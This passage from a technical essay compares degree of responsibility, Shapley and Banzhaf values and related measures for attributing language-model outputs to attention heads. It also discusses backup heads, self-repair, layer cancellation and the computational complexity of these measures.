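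The measures also differ because the outcome has a threshold. Without the threshold, the value v(S) is the score itself, which is the sum of the votes in S. Head i then adds its vote w_i to every set it joins, so its Shapley value, Banzhaf value and ablation effect all equal w_i, which gives 4, 2, 1, 1 and 1 in the example. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris similarly point out in a post that the interaction between two inputs is zero if the function is linear. If heads only add their votes, Shapley values for the logit difference are the same as the ablation effects but take more computation.

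### Redundant or indispensable?

The most important difference for studying redundancy appears when all the votes are equal. Suppose five heads each have a vote of 1, and the threshold q varies from 1, where any one head is enough, to 5, where all five are needed.

| Votes needed | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value | Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/16 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/5 | 1/4 |
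| 3 | 1/3 | 1/5 | 3/8 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 1/5 | 1/4 |
| 5 | 1 | 1/5 | 1/16 |

The Shapley value is 1/5 in every row because the five heads are interchangeable and their values must sum to 1. The Banzhaf value varies, but it is the same when any one head is enough and when all five are needed. Only the degree of responsibility rises steadily as the number of spare heads falls.

The forest fire example shows why. Lightning and the dropped match each have a Shapley value of 1/2 in both the dry forest, where either is enough to start the fire, and the wet forest, where both are needed. The first cause to arrive starts the fire in the dry forest, and the second starts it in the wet forest. Each cause comes first in one of the two possible orders and second in the other, so its average contribution is 1/2 in both forests. The Banzhaf values are also 1/2 in both.

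A researcher therefore can't tell from a Shapley value of 1/2 alone whether another head can replace this one or the outcome needs both. The Shapley value does improve on ablation by being nonzero for the heads of a redundant pair. If two heads share one outcome equally, each has a Shapley value of 1/2, and the ablation effect distinguishes the two cases: an effect of 0 indicates redundancy, while an effect of 1 indicates that the outcome needs both heads.

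The elections show the same difference. Suppose the players are the voters who supported the winner, and everyone else's vote stays fixed. When an 11–0 win becomes a 6–5 win, each supporter's degree of responsibility rises from 1/6 to 1. The Shapley value rises only from 1/11 to 1/6, because fewer supporters share the total. The Banzhaf value falls from 252/1024, about 0.25, to 1/32, because a supporter is now pivotal only if a randomly chosen group of the other supporters includes all five of them. This is the wrong direction for measuring whether the actual result depended on a voter, since the 6–5 result depends on every supporter and the 11–0 result depends on none.

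The Shapley value addresses the complaint that a winning voter in a 100–99 election has the same degree of responsibility as the only voter in a 1–0 election. It gives the first voter 1/100 and the second 1.

### Must the shares add up?

All three measures treat interchangeable heads alike and give zero to a head that never affects the outcome. Shapley values also add up to the whole group's result minus the result with every head ablated, a property that economists call efficiency and that researchers often cite in the Shapley value's favor. In the example with votes 4, 2, 1, 1 and 1, the Shapley values sum to 1, the Banzhaf values to 1.375 and the degrees of responsibility to 2.5.

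The second difference is that Shapley and Banzhaf values are additive. In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) give the example of accuracy on two test items, where a component's Shapley value for the combined accuracy is the sum of its values for each. The degree of responsibility is not additive because it applies only to yes-or-no outcomes, and the sum of two such outcomes is no longer yes or no. A researcher can average degrees over prompts, but the average generally differs from the degree for a combined outcome such as "the model gets at least 90% of the prompts right".

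The Shapley value is the only measure with all four properties. This is a strong reason to use it if a researcher wants all four, but it doesn't show that every measure of a component's role should have them, and efficiency is the most questionable of the four.

In moral philosophy, the pie fallacy is the assumption that each outcome comes with a fixed amount of responsibility to be divided. Michael Zimmerman criticized this assumption in 1985. In the earlier example, Jane and Julie each gave Bob a lethal dose of poison. If responsibility came in a fixed amount, Julie's involvement would halve Jane's share. Zimmerman denies this, because Jane did exactly what she would have done alone and her dose was enough to kill Bob.

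The case is less clear if each woman gives Bob half of a lethal dose. Zimmerman holds that Jane is still as responsible as a lone poisoner would be, since any cause needs other conditions to produce its effect, and Julie's dose is just one more. One can reply that Julie's dose is itself a cause, so Jane brought about only part of what killed him. On that view Jane is less responsible in the half-dose case, but adding a second culprit still doesn't always reduce the responsibility of the first.

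This argument counts against requiring a fixed total, but it does not support the degree of responsibility. Jane's degree is 1 if she acts alone, 1/2 if both women give lethal doses and 1 if each gives half a dose. Her Shapley values in the same cases are 1, 1/2 and 1/2. Her degree therefore falls when both women give lethal doses, even though both sides of the dispute agree that she is fully responsible in that case. They disagree about the half-dose case, where her degree is 1. The degrees don't have to add up to a fixed total, but other causes can still reduce a cause's degree, because the measure counts how many of them would have to be removed before that cause became decisive.

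Moral responsibility also depends on control and foresight, which attention heads don't have, so the philosophical dispute can't settle which number to use for a network, but it does suggest asking what a researcher wants to divide. Courts that award damages need the payments to add up to the victim's loss, even if responsibility has no fixed total. A logit difference of 9 is a quantity, like the loss, so shares of it that added up to 12 would be a mistake. "The model ranks the right token first" is an event, and there is no obvious reason the heads' roles in it should add up to 1.

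Dividing each degree by the sum of all the degrees does not produce useful shares. All five heads in the example would get 0.2, including the one with vote 4. With equal votes, each head would get 1/5 at every threshold, which removes the one advantage the degree had over the Shapley value.

### Counting more than one flipping set

A different objection is that a single contingency is too little evidence. Triantafyllou and colleagues credit Christel Baier and colleagues with observing that Chockler and Halpern's measure leaves out the number of causes an agent takes part in, which is evidence of the agent's power over the outcome. Triantafyllou and colleagues add that it leaves out the number of contingencies each cause has.

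Their repair is a weighted average. List every pair of a cause and a witness, and give pair c a weight b_c. As in the original degree, m_c counts the agent's actions in the cause, and k_c is the size of the cause and its contingency together. If each agent has a single action, the repaired degree is

Σ_c b_c · (m_c / k_c) / Σ_c b_c

The weights can differ between agents. Putting all of an agent's weight on the pair with the largest ratio gives the original degree, so the repair generalizes it.

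For heads that only add their votes, the average is over the minimal flipping sets. The five-head example has five such sets. With equal weights, the head with vote 4 is in all four sets of two, so it gets (4 × 1/2)/5 = 0.4. Each of the others is in one set of two and in the set of four, so it gets (1/2 + 1/4)/5 = 0.15. The head with the largest vote now gets a higher value than the others, and the values happen to add up to 1.

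Triantafyllou and colleagues also try weighting each pair by how much the change would have improved the result. The equivalent for heads is to weight each flipping set by the total votes it removes, which is 6 for the set with votes 4 and 2 and 5 for each of the others. The values become 0.404 for the head with vote 4, 0.163 for the head with vote 2 and 0.144 for each head with vote 1. This is the first measure of the yes-or-no outcome in this section that separates the head with vote 2 from the smallest ones, and it does so by using the score as well as the outcome.

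The repair can reverse a ranking. For a card game that ended in a draw, Triantafyllou and colleagues list 19 combinations of causes and witnesses that would have let two teammates win. One teammate could have won the game by changing only the opening card, so that player's degree of responsibility is 1. The other has a degree of 1/2, because changing that player's opening card would have won the game only if one more card also changed. But the second player's actions are part of the cause in 17 of the 19 combinations and the first player's in only 11, so responsibility shifts toward the second player as the average includes more combinations.

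A measure can also be stable because it depends on a single best case. When Triantafyllou and colleagues removed combinations that included unnecessary actions, the original Chockler–Halpern degree changed in only 1 of 250 simulated games. But it seemed the least stable of their measures under another correction, which moved some actions from causes to contingencies.

With equal weights, the average over minimal flipping sets has the same form as an index that John Deegan and Edward Packel proposed for voting in 1978. They assumed that only minimal winning coalitions form, that all of these are equally likely and that the members of each share its value equally:

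DP_i = (1/|M|) Σ 1/|S|

Here M is the collection of minimal coalitions, and the sum runs over those that contain i. Where the degree of responsibility takes only the largest 1/|S|, the Deegan–Packel index adds up 1/|S| over all the sets that contain i and divides by the total number of sets. (In the five-head example, the minimal winning coalitions and the minimal flipping sets are the same. In general they differ, and a researcher who studies ablation should use the flipping sets.)

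Averaging over minimal sets removes ties, but it has a serious defect, because it can give a lower value to a head with more votes. Take votes 7, 4, 3, 3 and 3 with a threshold of 10. A flipping set must remove more than 10 votes. The minimal ones are {7, 4}, three sets that combine 7 with two of the 3s, and {4, 3, 3, 3}. The head with vote 4 gets (1/2 + 1/4)/5 = 0.15, while each head with vote 3 gets (1/3 + 1/3 + 1/4)/5, or about 0.18. The heads with vote 3 get more because there are more ways to combine them. The degree of responsibility and the Banzhaf value both rank the head with vote 4 above those with vote 3, with degrees of 1/2 and 1/3 and Banzhaf values of 5/16 and 3/16.

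The philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees took a similar approach in *Degrees of Causation* (2009). They start from a test used in legal theory, in which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. An action's degree of causation is the number of sufficient sets in which it is necessary, divided by the sum of these counts over all actions. If every sufficient set counts, the five heads are necessary in 14, 2, 2, 2 and 2 sets. The first head's share is then 7/11 and each of the others' is 1/11, which are the Banzhaf values rescaled to add up to 1. If only minimal sets count, the first head's share is 1/3 and each of the others' is 1/6. Either way, the shares always add up to 1, so adding another sufficient cause reduces the share of every other cause.

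### Shapley values for neurons and heads

Interpretability researchers have used Shapley values far more than degrees of responsibility. Ghorbani and Zou computed them for the 17,216 filters (units that each detect one pattern across an image) of the image classifier Inception-v3. They removed a filter by fixing its output at its mean, and divided the network's accuracy among the filters. Removing the ten filters with the highest values lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top twenty lowered it to 8%. Removing twenty random filters did not change accuracy.

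They also compared the method with simple ablation on four image classes. Removing the filters with the highest Shapley values for a class damaged recognition of that class more than removing those with the largest individual ablation effects. We would expect this if some important filters have substitutes, although Shapley values would also do better if filters interacted in other ways.

An exact calculation is impractical for so many components, so researchers sample orders at random. On a smaller network with 2,976 filters, Ghorbani and Zou found that plain sampling took about 100,000 samples. Their method needed fewer than 10,000 for most filters because it stopped sampling those that were clearly inside or outside the top group. They also stopped calculating contributions once so many filters were missing that the network no longer worked.

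*Shapley Head Pruning* (2022) applied Shapley values to attention heads in multilingual models. It gives each head an on/off gate and defines the head's value as the average improvement from opening that gate. Fekete and Bjerva (2024), in *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*, used the same formula on BERT and RoBERTa, two language models with 144 heads each. An exact calculation would take 2¹⁴⁴ evaluations, about 2 × 10⁴³, so they sampled orders in which to remove the heads and stopped following each order once fewer than half of the heads remained.

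Both shortcuts leave out contingencies with many ablations, so the resulting values depend more on networks close to the intact one. This makes them somewhat more like degrees of responsibility than the formula suggests. Fekete and Bjerva's sampling also stopped once the sign of a head's value was clear, so small differences between heads with the same sign mean little.

The models had to decide which of two sentences was grammatical, for 67 types of construction. Removing the ten heads with the highest values for a construction, 7% of the total, lowered accuracy considerably, and accuracy fell almost linearly as more of the top heads were removed. If the heads were strongly redundant, accuracy would change little at first and then drop steeply once the substitutes ran out. But the figures are averages over many constructions, and averaging can hide steep drops that occur at different points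 for different constructions.

Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, scaled the method up to Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 256 experts (sub-networks, of which the model uses two per layer for each token). They sampled 1,000 orders, and the calculation took just under nine days on one A100 processor. The model's accuracy on math word problems was about 65%, and removing the 70 experts that contributed least to arithmetic lowered it by 14%. Removing a single high-contributing expert lowered it by about as much, and removing the top 40 reduced it to zero.

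Dixit and colleagues interpret the small loss from removing 70 experts as a possible sign of redundancy, but the loss would also be small if those experts did almost nothing. The researchers acknowledge that you can't detect overlap between two units from their individual contributions, and propose analyzing pairs as well. The wet and dry forests show that this limitation comes from the measure itself, so more samples wouldn't remove it.

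The calculation takes far less computation when there are few players. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) divides one head's importance among its three input channels: the queries and keys, which determine where the head attends, and the values, which determine what it copies. Three players have only eight combinations, so the calculation is exact, and the shares add up to the head's total importance. This property, called efficiency, is useful here because the aim is to split a known quantity.

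Another way to save computation is to include only pairwise interactions. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) does this for attention heads in GPT-2, BERT and TinyLlama, and prunes the heads with the lowest values. Its value function is the entropy of the heads' attention patterns, which measures how varied they are, so a head's score doesn't show whether the head affects the model's answer.

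The pairwise formula is also risky for redundant heads. It starts with a head's own entropy H and adds half of its interaction with each other head. If the value of a group is its joint entropy, two heads with identical patterns have an interaction of −H. With two copies, each gets H/2, which is the correct Shapley value. With four copies, each gets H − 3H/2 = −H/2, but the correct value is H/4. All four would be among the first heads pruned, although pruning them all would lose a pattern that keeping any one of them would preserve.

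*ProxySPEX* (2025) instead learns which interactions matter by modelling how a network responds when different sets of heads are missing, then uses the model to choose which heads to prune. Versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pruned this way answered more history questions correctly than versions pruned with a purely linear model. This suggests that interactions between heads affect accuracy, but it doesn't show that the heads' votes interact. Accuracy depends on which answer scores highest, and such a threshold can create interactions even when the votes simply add.

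Two papers from 2026 question whether contributions should be averaged. One of them, *MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026), gives an example in which three variables form a chain leading to an outcome, and each is the previous one plus noise. The first two variables add no information once the last is known, but their Shapley values are still 2/6 and 5/6, compared with 11/6 for the last. *MinShap* replaces the average contribution with the smallest one, so a variable scores above zero only if it helps in every context. The paper proposes using the method for attention heads and circuits as well as for input variables.

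The method assumes that a component that adds nothing to some set also adds nothing to any larger set. Thresholds violate this assumption. If an outcome needs two heads, adding one has no effect unless the other is already present. Each head's smallest contribution is therefore zero, so the method would classify both as redundant even though both are indispensable.

*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) reports three numbers for each component instead of one. Uniqueness is the component's smallest contribution in any context. Redundancy is its contribution on its own minus its uniqueness, and synergy is its largest contribution minus its contribution on its own. In the dry forest, each cause has uniqueness 0, redundancy 1 and synergy 0. In the wet forest, the values are 0, 0 and 1, so these numbers distinguish the two cases, while the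 Shapley values are the same in both.

It is less helpful for the heads with votes 4, 2, 1, 1 and 1. None of them reaches the threshold alone, so all five get 0, 0 and 1, which classifies them as purely synergistic even though removing any one of them leaves the outcome unchanged. This happens because the calculation starts from an empty network and adds heads, while the degree of responsibility starts from the complete network and removes them.

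Aghilar and colleagues applied their method to ten heads in GPT-2 on the task of choosing which of two names correctly completes a sentence. Ten heads have only 1,024 combinations, so they could test every one instead of sampling. They report that the method separated redundant heads from synergistic ones. One head had negative uniqueness, meaning that its presence made the prediction worse in at least one context. If each head's contribution to the right name's lead were fixed, a head that helps in one context couldn't do harm in another, at least if the measure of success always improves as that lead grows.

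## What happens when heads back each other up instead of voting?

The voting formula assumes that ablating one head leaves every other head's contribution unchanged. Backup heads violate this assumption because they contribute more when another head is ablated. The degree of responsibility still applies to them, but its value depends on whether the tester lets their contributions change after the ablation.

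### A primary head and its backup

Suppose a primary head P adds 2 to the logit difference. A backup head B, in a later layer, adds 0 while P is active and 2 once someone ablates P. The outcome occurs if the total is at least 1.

Ablating P alone doesn't change the total, because B takes over. Ablating B alone doesn't change it either, since B was already contributing 0. The total falls below 1 only if both are ablated.

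Under Definition 3.2, the tester can freeze B at its actual value, 0, and then ablate P. The total drops to 0, so P is pivotal. No other variable has moved from its actual value, so k = 0 and P has degree 1. B has degree 0 because it contributed nothing in the intact network for the tester to remove. This case has the same structure as the one in which Suzy's rock reaches the bottle before Billy's.

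This way of counting k looks odd here. An experimenter has to intervene on two heads to flip the answer, and freezing B at 0 is in practice the same operation as zero-ablating it, yet k is 0. If freezing a variable also counted toward k, k would be 1 and P would have degree 1/2. The measure as restated for Halpern's modified definition also gives 1/2, because the cause contains only P and the frozen set contains only B.

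A researcher could also represent each head in the model by only an on/off switch, without its output. The total is then 2 with both heads on, 2 with either one off, and 0 with both off. Swapping the heads leaves these totals the same, so no measure based on them alone can distinguish the primary from the backup. Each head gets degree 1/2, like the lightning and the match in the dry forest.

| Version of the measure | Primary | Backup |
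|---|---|---|
| Definition 3.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Definition 3.2, with frozen variables counted | 1/2 | 0 |
| Only on/off switches as variables | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The first two rows depend on a state in which P is off and B stays silent, which the model's equations rule out. Dyrkolbotn raises the same objection to the contingency in which Billy throws and misses. If the model contains only the outputs of P and B, disallowing such states leaves P without a valid contingency. P then has degree 0, and no head is responsible for the answer. If the model also has a switch for B, the tester can turn B off, and P has degree 1/2.

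The objection is weaker for networks than for rocks. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, point out that any ablation may put a network into a state that no input could produce, so freezing B is no worse in this respect than ablating P.

Dyrkolbotn also proposes a principle that helps choose between the models. A potential cause should count as preempted only if some variable that is not itself a cause shows that it was blocked. B's output of 0 shows that B was blocked. The model with only switches has no such variable, so both heads count as causes in it.

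### Surviving failures

P has degree 1 under Definition 3.2, but ablating any one head leaves the outcome unchanged. Here, then, a highest degree of 1 does not mean that a single failure can flip the outcome, as it does for heads that only vote.

Adding backups makes the error larger. Suppose there are r backups in a fixed order, and each adds 2 only if P and every backup before it are missing. The outcome survives any r failures, but P still has degree 1 because the tester can freeze all the backups at 0 without increasing k. Counting the frozen variables gives 1/(r + 1), which matches the r + 1 failures needed to change the outcome.

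Chockler and Halpern advise that no component of a fault-tolerant system should have a high degree of responsibility. An engineer following this advice might respond to P's degree of 1 by adding another backup, but the degree would stay at 1. The existing backup would also be hard to find, because its degree is 0, the same as that of a head that does nothing.

The backup does show up if the researcher applies the definition to the network with P already ablated. B then contributes 2 and is pivotal, so it has degree 1. Mueller suggests searching for preempted causes this way. But ablating P alone doesn't reveal P, so the researcher would first have to find it by looking at what it writes to the residual stream.

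### Direct and total effects

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) treats a transformer as a structural causal model and defines these two ways of measuring a component. The total effect is the change in the output when the effects of an intervention can spread through the whole network. The direct effect includes only the change that passes straight from the component to the output, with everything in between held at its original value. In the two-head model, ablating P has a direct effect of −2 and a total effect of 0.

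Definition 3.2 allows the test that measures the direct effect, so it gives P degree 1. It also allows freezing some later components while letting others respond. A head therefore has degree 1 if ablating it flips the outcome under at least one choice of what to freeze. The model with only switches corresponds to the total effect, because later components always respond in it.

If the tester freezes or ablates every other component, no contribution can change in response to anything else. The voting formula then applies to what each component wrote in the intact network, apart from the final rescaling. Definition 3.2 thus counts a backup's actual contribution as its vote, not the contribution it would have made if needed, so a silent backup gets a responsibility of 0.

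Rushing and Nanda measure the difference between the two effects on the logit of the correct next token, and call it self-repair:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Here Δlogit is the measured change in the logit after a head is ablated, and ΔDE is the change in that head's direct effect. In the paper's example, a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, so self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. In the two-head model, self-repair is 0 − (−2) = 2, so the repair is complete.

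We can use the same quantities to see when the choice of effect matters. Measure everything on the logit difference, and let p be a head's direct contribution, r the self-repair after its ablation and m the margin. With later components frozen, the ablation flips the outcome if p > m. If they can respond, it flips the outcome only if p − r > m. The two tests therefore disagree when

p − r ≤ m < p

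For a head with p = 0.5 and r = 0.3, they disagree only for margins from 0.2 up to 0.5. If the answer leads by several logits, the head isn't pivotal either way.

Self-repair still affects how many other heads must be removed. Suppose the margin is 3.1 and many heads each contribute 0.5 to it. With later components frozen, seven ablations flip the answer, so each head has degree 1/7. If later components always restore 60% of the loss, each ablation lowers the margin by only 0.2, and flipping the answer takes sixteen ablations. The model with only switches would then give each head degree 1/16. A constant 60% is unlikely in practice, because the backups may run out or may be among the ablated heads.

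### Name movers and the Hydra effect

The best-known backup heads come from a 2022 study of GPT-2 small by Kevin Wang and colleagues. The model had to supply the right name at the end of sentences like the one about Mary and John, which Chen and colleagues later used too. Certain heads, which the researchers called name movers, copied the right name to the output. When the researchers ablated these heads, other heads in later layers, which they called backup name movers, took over some of the copying.

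*Copy Suppression* (2023) examined how the later heads respond when the name movers are removed. The backup heads normally pay less attention to a name once the name movers have written it into the residual stream. Without the name movers, they attend to the name more and raise its logit.

Two other heads, which the paper calls negative heads, instead attend more to a name that earlier heads have already promoted, and they lower its logit. When the name movers are ablated, these heads attend to the name less and so suppress it less. They account for 39% of the self-repair on the task, so much of what looks like backup is reduced suppression of the answer.

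McGrath and colleagues looked for compensation in a larger model, a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. They gave it factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played (baseball), and measured each layer's effect on the logit of the model's top answer. To ablate a layer, they replaced its output with its output on 15 other prompts.

For most prompts and layers, the direct effect of an ablation was larger than its total effect. The researchers had expected the total effect to be at least as large, since an ablation can also disrupt later components. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute substantially more. They named this partial compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. The model had been trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, so the effect does not require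 it.

In the same experiments, some MLP layers counteracted the attention layers. They lowered the top answer when an attention layer strongly raised it, and lowered it less after that attention layer was ablated. McGrath and colleagues call the individual examples largely anecdotal evidence and follow them with a broader analysis. Because the experiments ablated whole layers, they do not show whether one head can replace another.

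### Self-repair on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda tested individual heads on ordinary text, using a million tokens of training data for Pythia-1B. They replaced one head's output at a time with its output on unrelated text and compared the change in the correct token's logit with the head's direct effect. They also tested other models, and found self-repair in many heads in the later layers.

The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so ablating the head improved the prediction. Under Definition 3.2, such a head could still have degree 1, because the tester can freeze the components that overcompensated. Some heads with a sizable direct effect, such as one in layer 20 of Pythia-410M, showed no clear relation between direct effect and the change in the logit.

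Part of the repair came from the final LayerNorm, because ablating a head often shrinks the scale it divides by and so amplifies what remains. If S is the scale before the ablation and S′ the scale after it, and later heads and MLP layers stay fixed, the change is

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, and a head contributes 0.5 of that. A scale ratio of just 1.02 adds 0.3 to the logit, while removing the head subtracts 0.51. The logit therefore falls by only 0.21, even though no other component has responded.

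Rushing and Nanda looked at the 2% of tokens where one head in Pythia-160M had its largest direct effect. The scale shrank on 91% of these tokens when they resampled the head's output, 99% when they replaced it with its mean and 100% when they replaced it with zero.

Rushing and Nanda put LayerNorm's share at about 30%, but they describe the figure in two ways. They measure it as a share of the head's direct effect, with extreme values capped, while in the summary and discussion they call it a share of the self-repair. In the example with a direct effect of 0.5 and self-repair of 0.3, LayerNorm would account for 0.15 on the first description and 0.09 on the second. They advise treating the number as an indication that the mechanism exists, not as a precise estimate.

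The part of self-repair that comes from the final rescaling hardly matters for the degree of responsibility, because without a bias the rescaling can't change which of two tokens ranks higher. A researcher who measures only logits may therefore think that another component preserved the answer, when the remaining votes were already enough.

### Repair without a backup

Rushing and Nanda traced some of the remaining repair to individual neurons in the MLP layers. When they ablated a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M, the neuron that repaired the most usually had a negative contribution before the ablation and a less negative one after it. They call the original behavior erasure and its reduction anti-erasure. A few neurons often did much of the repair, but they varied from token to token. No neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens where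 repair was strongest.

In a simple example of erasure, one component adds x to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x. Ablating the first component removes both contributions, so the logit falls by 0.3x instead of x. That counts as self-repair of 0.7x, although no backup component replaced the first one.

Definition 3.2 handles this case poorly. Suppose head P adds 2, a later component N subtracts 1.4 in response, and the rest of the network adds 1. The total is 1.6, and the outcome requires at least 0.5. Ablating P also stops N from subtracting, which leaves 1. Ablating N alone leaves 3, and ablating both leaves 1. None of these ablations flips the outcome.

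But if the tester freezes N at −1.4 and ablates P, the total becomes −0.4. P therefore has degree 1, or 1/2 if frozen variables count. Counting them gave the right answer for silent backups, but here it would wrongly imply that two failures could flip the outcome, since N keeps subtracting only because it is frozen and not ablated. The model with only switches gives both components degree 0, which is correct for the question of whether failures can flip the outcome.

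Halpern discusses a variant of the antidote example with the same structure. In it, the assassin poisons the coffee only because the antidote is there, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. The victim survives, and would also have survived if the bodyguard had done nothing. All three versions of Halpern's definition count the antidote as a cause of survival, since the victim would have died if the coffee had contained the poison but not the antidote. Halpern finds this unreasonable and rules it out by treating poison without the antidote as abnormal. Excluding the state in which N subtracts without P would likewise give P degree 0.

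Dyrkolbotn takes a different view of a similar case, in which one voter always votes the opposite of another. He says it isn't obvious whether the second voter causes a candidate to win, but accepts the analysis in which that voter does. For a network, the choice depends on what the researcher wants to know. P did push toward the answer, and its direct effect measures that push. A researcher who wants to know whether the model needs P should let N respond.

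### Layers that correct each other

More recent evidence suggests that this kind of cancellation is common. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) compared the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream, using about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, adjacent layers tended to write partly opposite vectors. The cosine similarity between these vectors averaged about −0.2 and reached −0.4 for some pairs of layers, where 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means exact opposites.

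If two such vectors have the same length, a similarity of −0.2 means that the later layer cancels 20% of what the earlier one wrote. Patrawala and colleagues also intervened on the earlier layer and found that the later layer adjusted its correction to the strength of the earlier contribution. This dependence matters because two layers could write opposite vectors without either responding to the other. The later layer cancelled changes one for one in some directions and reinforced them in a smaller set of others.

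Patrawala and colleagues distinguish this correction from self-repair because it happens on ordinary text, without ablation. But it should produce self-repair when a researcher ablates the earlier layer, because the later layer would then have less to correct. In directions where the correction is one for one, the earlier layer could have a large direct effect but almost no lasting influence, and a degree of responsibility calculated from direct contributions would then overstate its role.

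We can't convert the cosine similarities into degrees of responsibility, because they describe layers rather than heads, and the whole vector rather than the part that affects a particular answer. Researchers discovered backup heads in GPT-2, where the pattern was absent, so backup can occur without it. Its absence there is also a reason not to assume that GPT-2's mix of backup and erasure is typical of newer models.

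Training appears to produce the pattern. In OLMo 7B, it was absent 5% of the way through training, had begun to appear by 21%, and then grew stronger.

*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) studies a different kind of repair, in which a model recovers from corrupted input. To test whether the recovery depends on particular heads, the paper disables a random 4 or 6 of the 8 heads in one layer, or all 8. It disables a head by making it attend equally to all earlier positions. Disabling heads in groups can disable a head together with a substitute in the same layer, but a substitute in a later layer could still take over, as B does in the two-head model.

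### When is a backup also a voter?

Mueller classifies backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption. That fits a backup head that contributes nothing until the primary head is missing, but a real backup may already contribute something. Suppose the primary head P adds 2, while the backup head B adds 0.5 in the intact network and 1.7 after P is ablated. The total is then 2.5 in the intact network, 2 without B, 1.7 without P and 0 without both. The table shows how the heads' degrees of responsibility depend on the threshold.

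| Threshold | P, Definition 3.2 | B, Definition 3.2 | P, switches only | B, switches only | Failures survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1.8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.4, B's ordinary contribution is enough, so this is overdetermination and the heads behave like voters. At a threshold of 1, removing P leaves the answer unchanged only because B increases its contribution. This is preemption, and it is the only row where the two models differ. At 1.8, B still increases its contribution, but not enough to preserve the answer. At 2.2, the answer requires both heads.

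The same pair of heads can therefore be a case of preemption for one outcome and of overdetermination for another. To tell which, a researcher needs to know the threshold and B's contribution before and after P is ablated. An increase in B's contribution shows only that B responds to the loss of P.

Rushing and Nanda's method provides these measurements by splitting self-repair into the changes in later heads, the changes in later MLP layers and the effect of LayerNorm. A researcher can then separate components that add more support from those that oppose the answer less. Only components that add support can be backups, and any of these that already supported the answer in the intact network are also voters.

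A head's role can also differ between prompts. Rushing and Nanda note that the backup name movers sometimes move names on ordinary text without any ablation, so they don't act only as backups. These heads also began to move names when Rushing and Nanda gave them the residual stream that the name movers normally read. A backup name mover with degree 0 on one set of prompts can therefore be pivotal on another, and its average degree over varied text may be well above zero.

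## Can the measure be computed in a real network?

A computer can find a head's degree of responsibility quickly if the heads' contributions simply add up, or if the head becomes pivotal after very few other ablations. In other cases, no known method is both exact and fast. Searching through large combinations of heads also means ablating many heads at once, which may break the model no matter how much computing power is available.

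### The worst case

Finding the smallest contingency is hard, but checking a proposed one is easy. The check ablates the heads in the contingency to see whether the answer stays the same, then also ablates the head in question to see whether the answer changes. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly. Its hardest problems are called NP-complete, and nobody has found a fast method for any of them. Eiter and Lukasiewicz showed that deciding whether something is a cause is NP-complete when every variable has two possible values.

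In *What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?*, Chockler, Halpern and Kupferman show how to compute the degree from yes-or-no questions. They ask whether k is at most some number in the middle of its range, discard the half that the answer rules out, and repeat. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so for any one of them, either k is between 0 and 143 or no contingency exists. Eight questions are enough to decide among these 145 possibilities. Computing the degree in two-valued models is FP^NP[log n]-complete, which means that a fast program could do it by calling a solver for NP problems about log n times, and that no other task of this kind is harder.

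The binary search keeps the number of questions small but doesn't make any of them easy. For a GPT-2 head, the first question would be whether k is at most 71, and 2¹⁴² sets of other heads (about 5.6 × 10⁴²) have at most 71 members.

Chockler and colleagues prove that the problem is this hard by using the standard puzzle of finding the largest group of people at a party who all know each other. They construct a model in which a variable X becomes pivotal only when enough people have left that those remaining all know each other. If there are ten people and the largest such group has four, six must leave, so k = 6 and X has degree 1/7. Anyone who could compute degrees quickly could therefore solve the party puzzle quickly.

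With more than two values per variable, even the check becomes hard. Part (b) of the definition requires the outcome to survive every way of resetting the variables in Z, and there can be exponentially many. Chockler and Halpern prove that the general problem is FP^Σ2P[log n]-complete, where Σ2P is a class one level above NP. Two-valued models escape this under the original definition because the resets turn out to be unnecessary. They don't escape it under the updated definition, as *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (2014) proves, since the outcome must then also survive every part of the contingency. (For the modified definition, Halpern shows that deciding whether a single event is a cause is NP-complete, but that result doesn't cover the degree.)

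The updated definition is better when some heads oppose the answer, and its extra computation is unnecessary if votes simply add. In that case, ablating an opposing head only makes the answer harder to flip, so a researcher can leave those heads out of every contingency.

### Heads with fixed votes

Voting models are much simpler than the models in these proofs, but the measure can still be hard to compute for them. Suppose all votes are whole numbers and the head under test has a vote of 1. The votes of the other ablated heads must then add up to exactly T − q, the margin. Finding numbers in a list that add up to a given total is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete.

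For example, let the other votes be 5, 8, 12, 17 and 21. If the margin is 30, removing 5, 8 and 17 makes the head pivotal. No smaller set adds up to 30, so k = 3 and the degree is 1/4. If the margin is 31, no combination adds up to it and the degree is 0. There is no obvious way to tell without checking the combinations.

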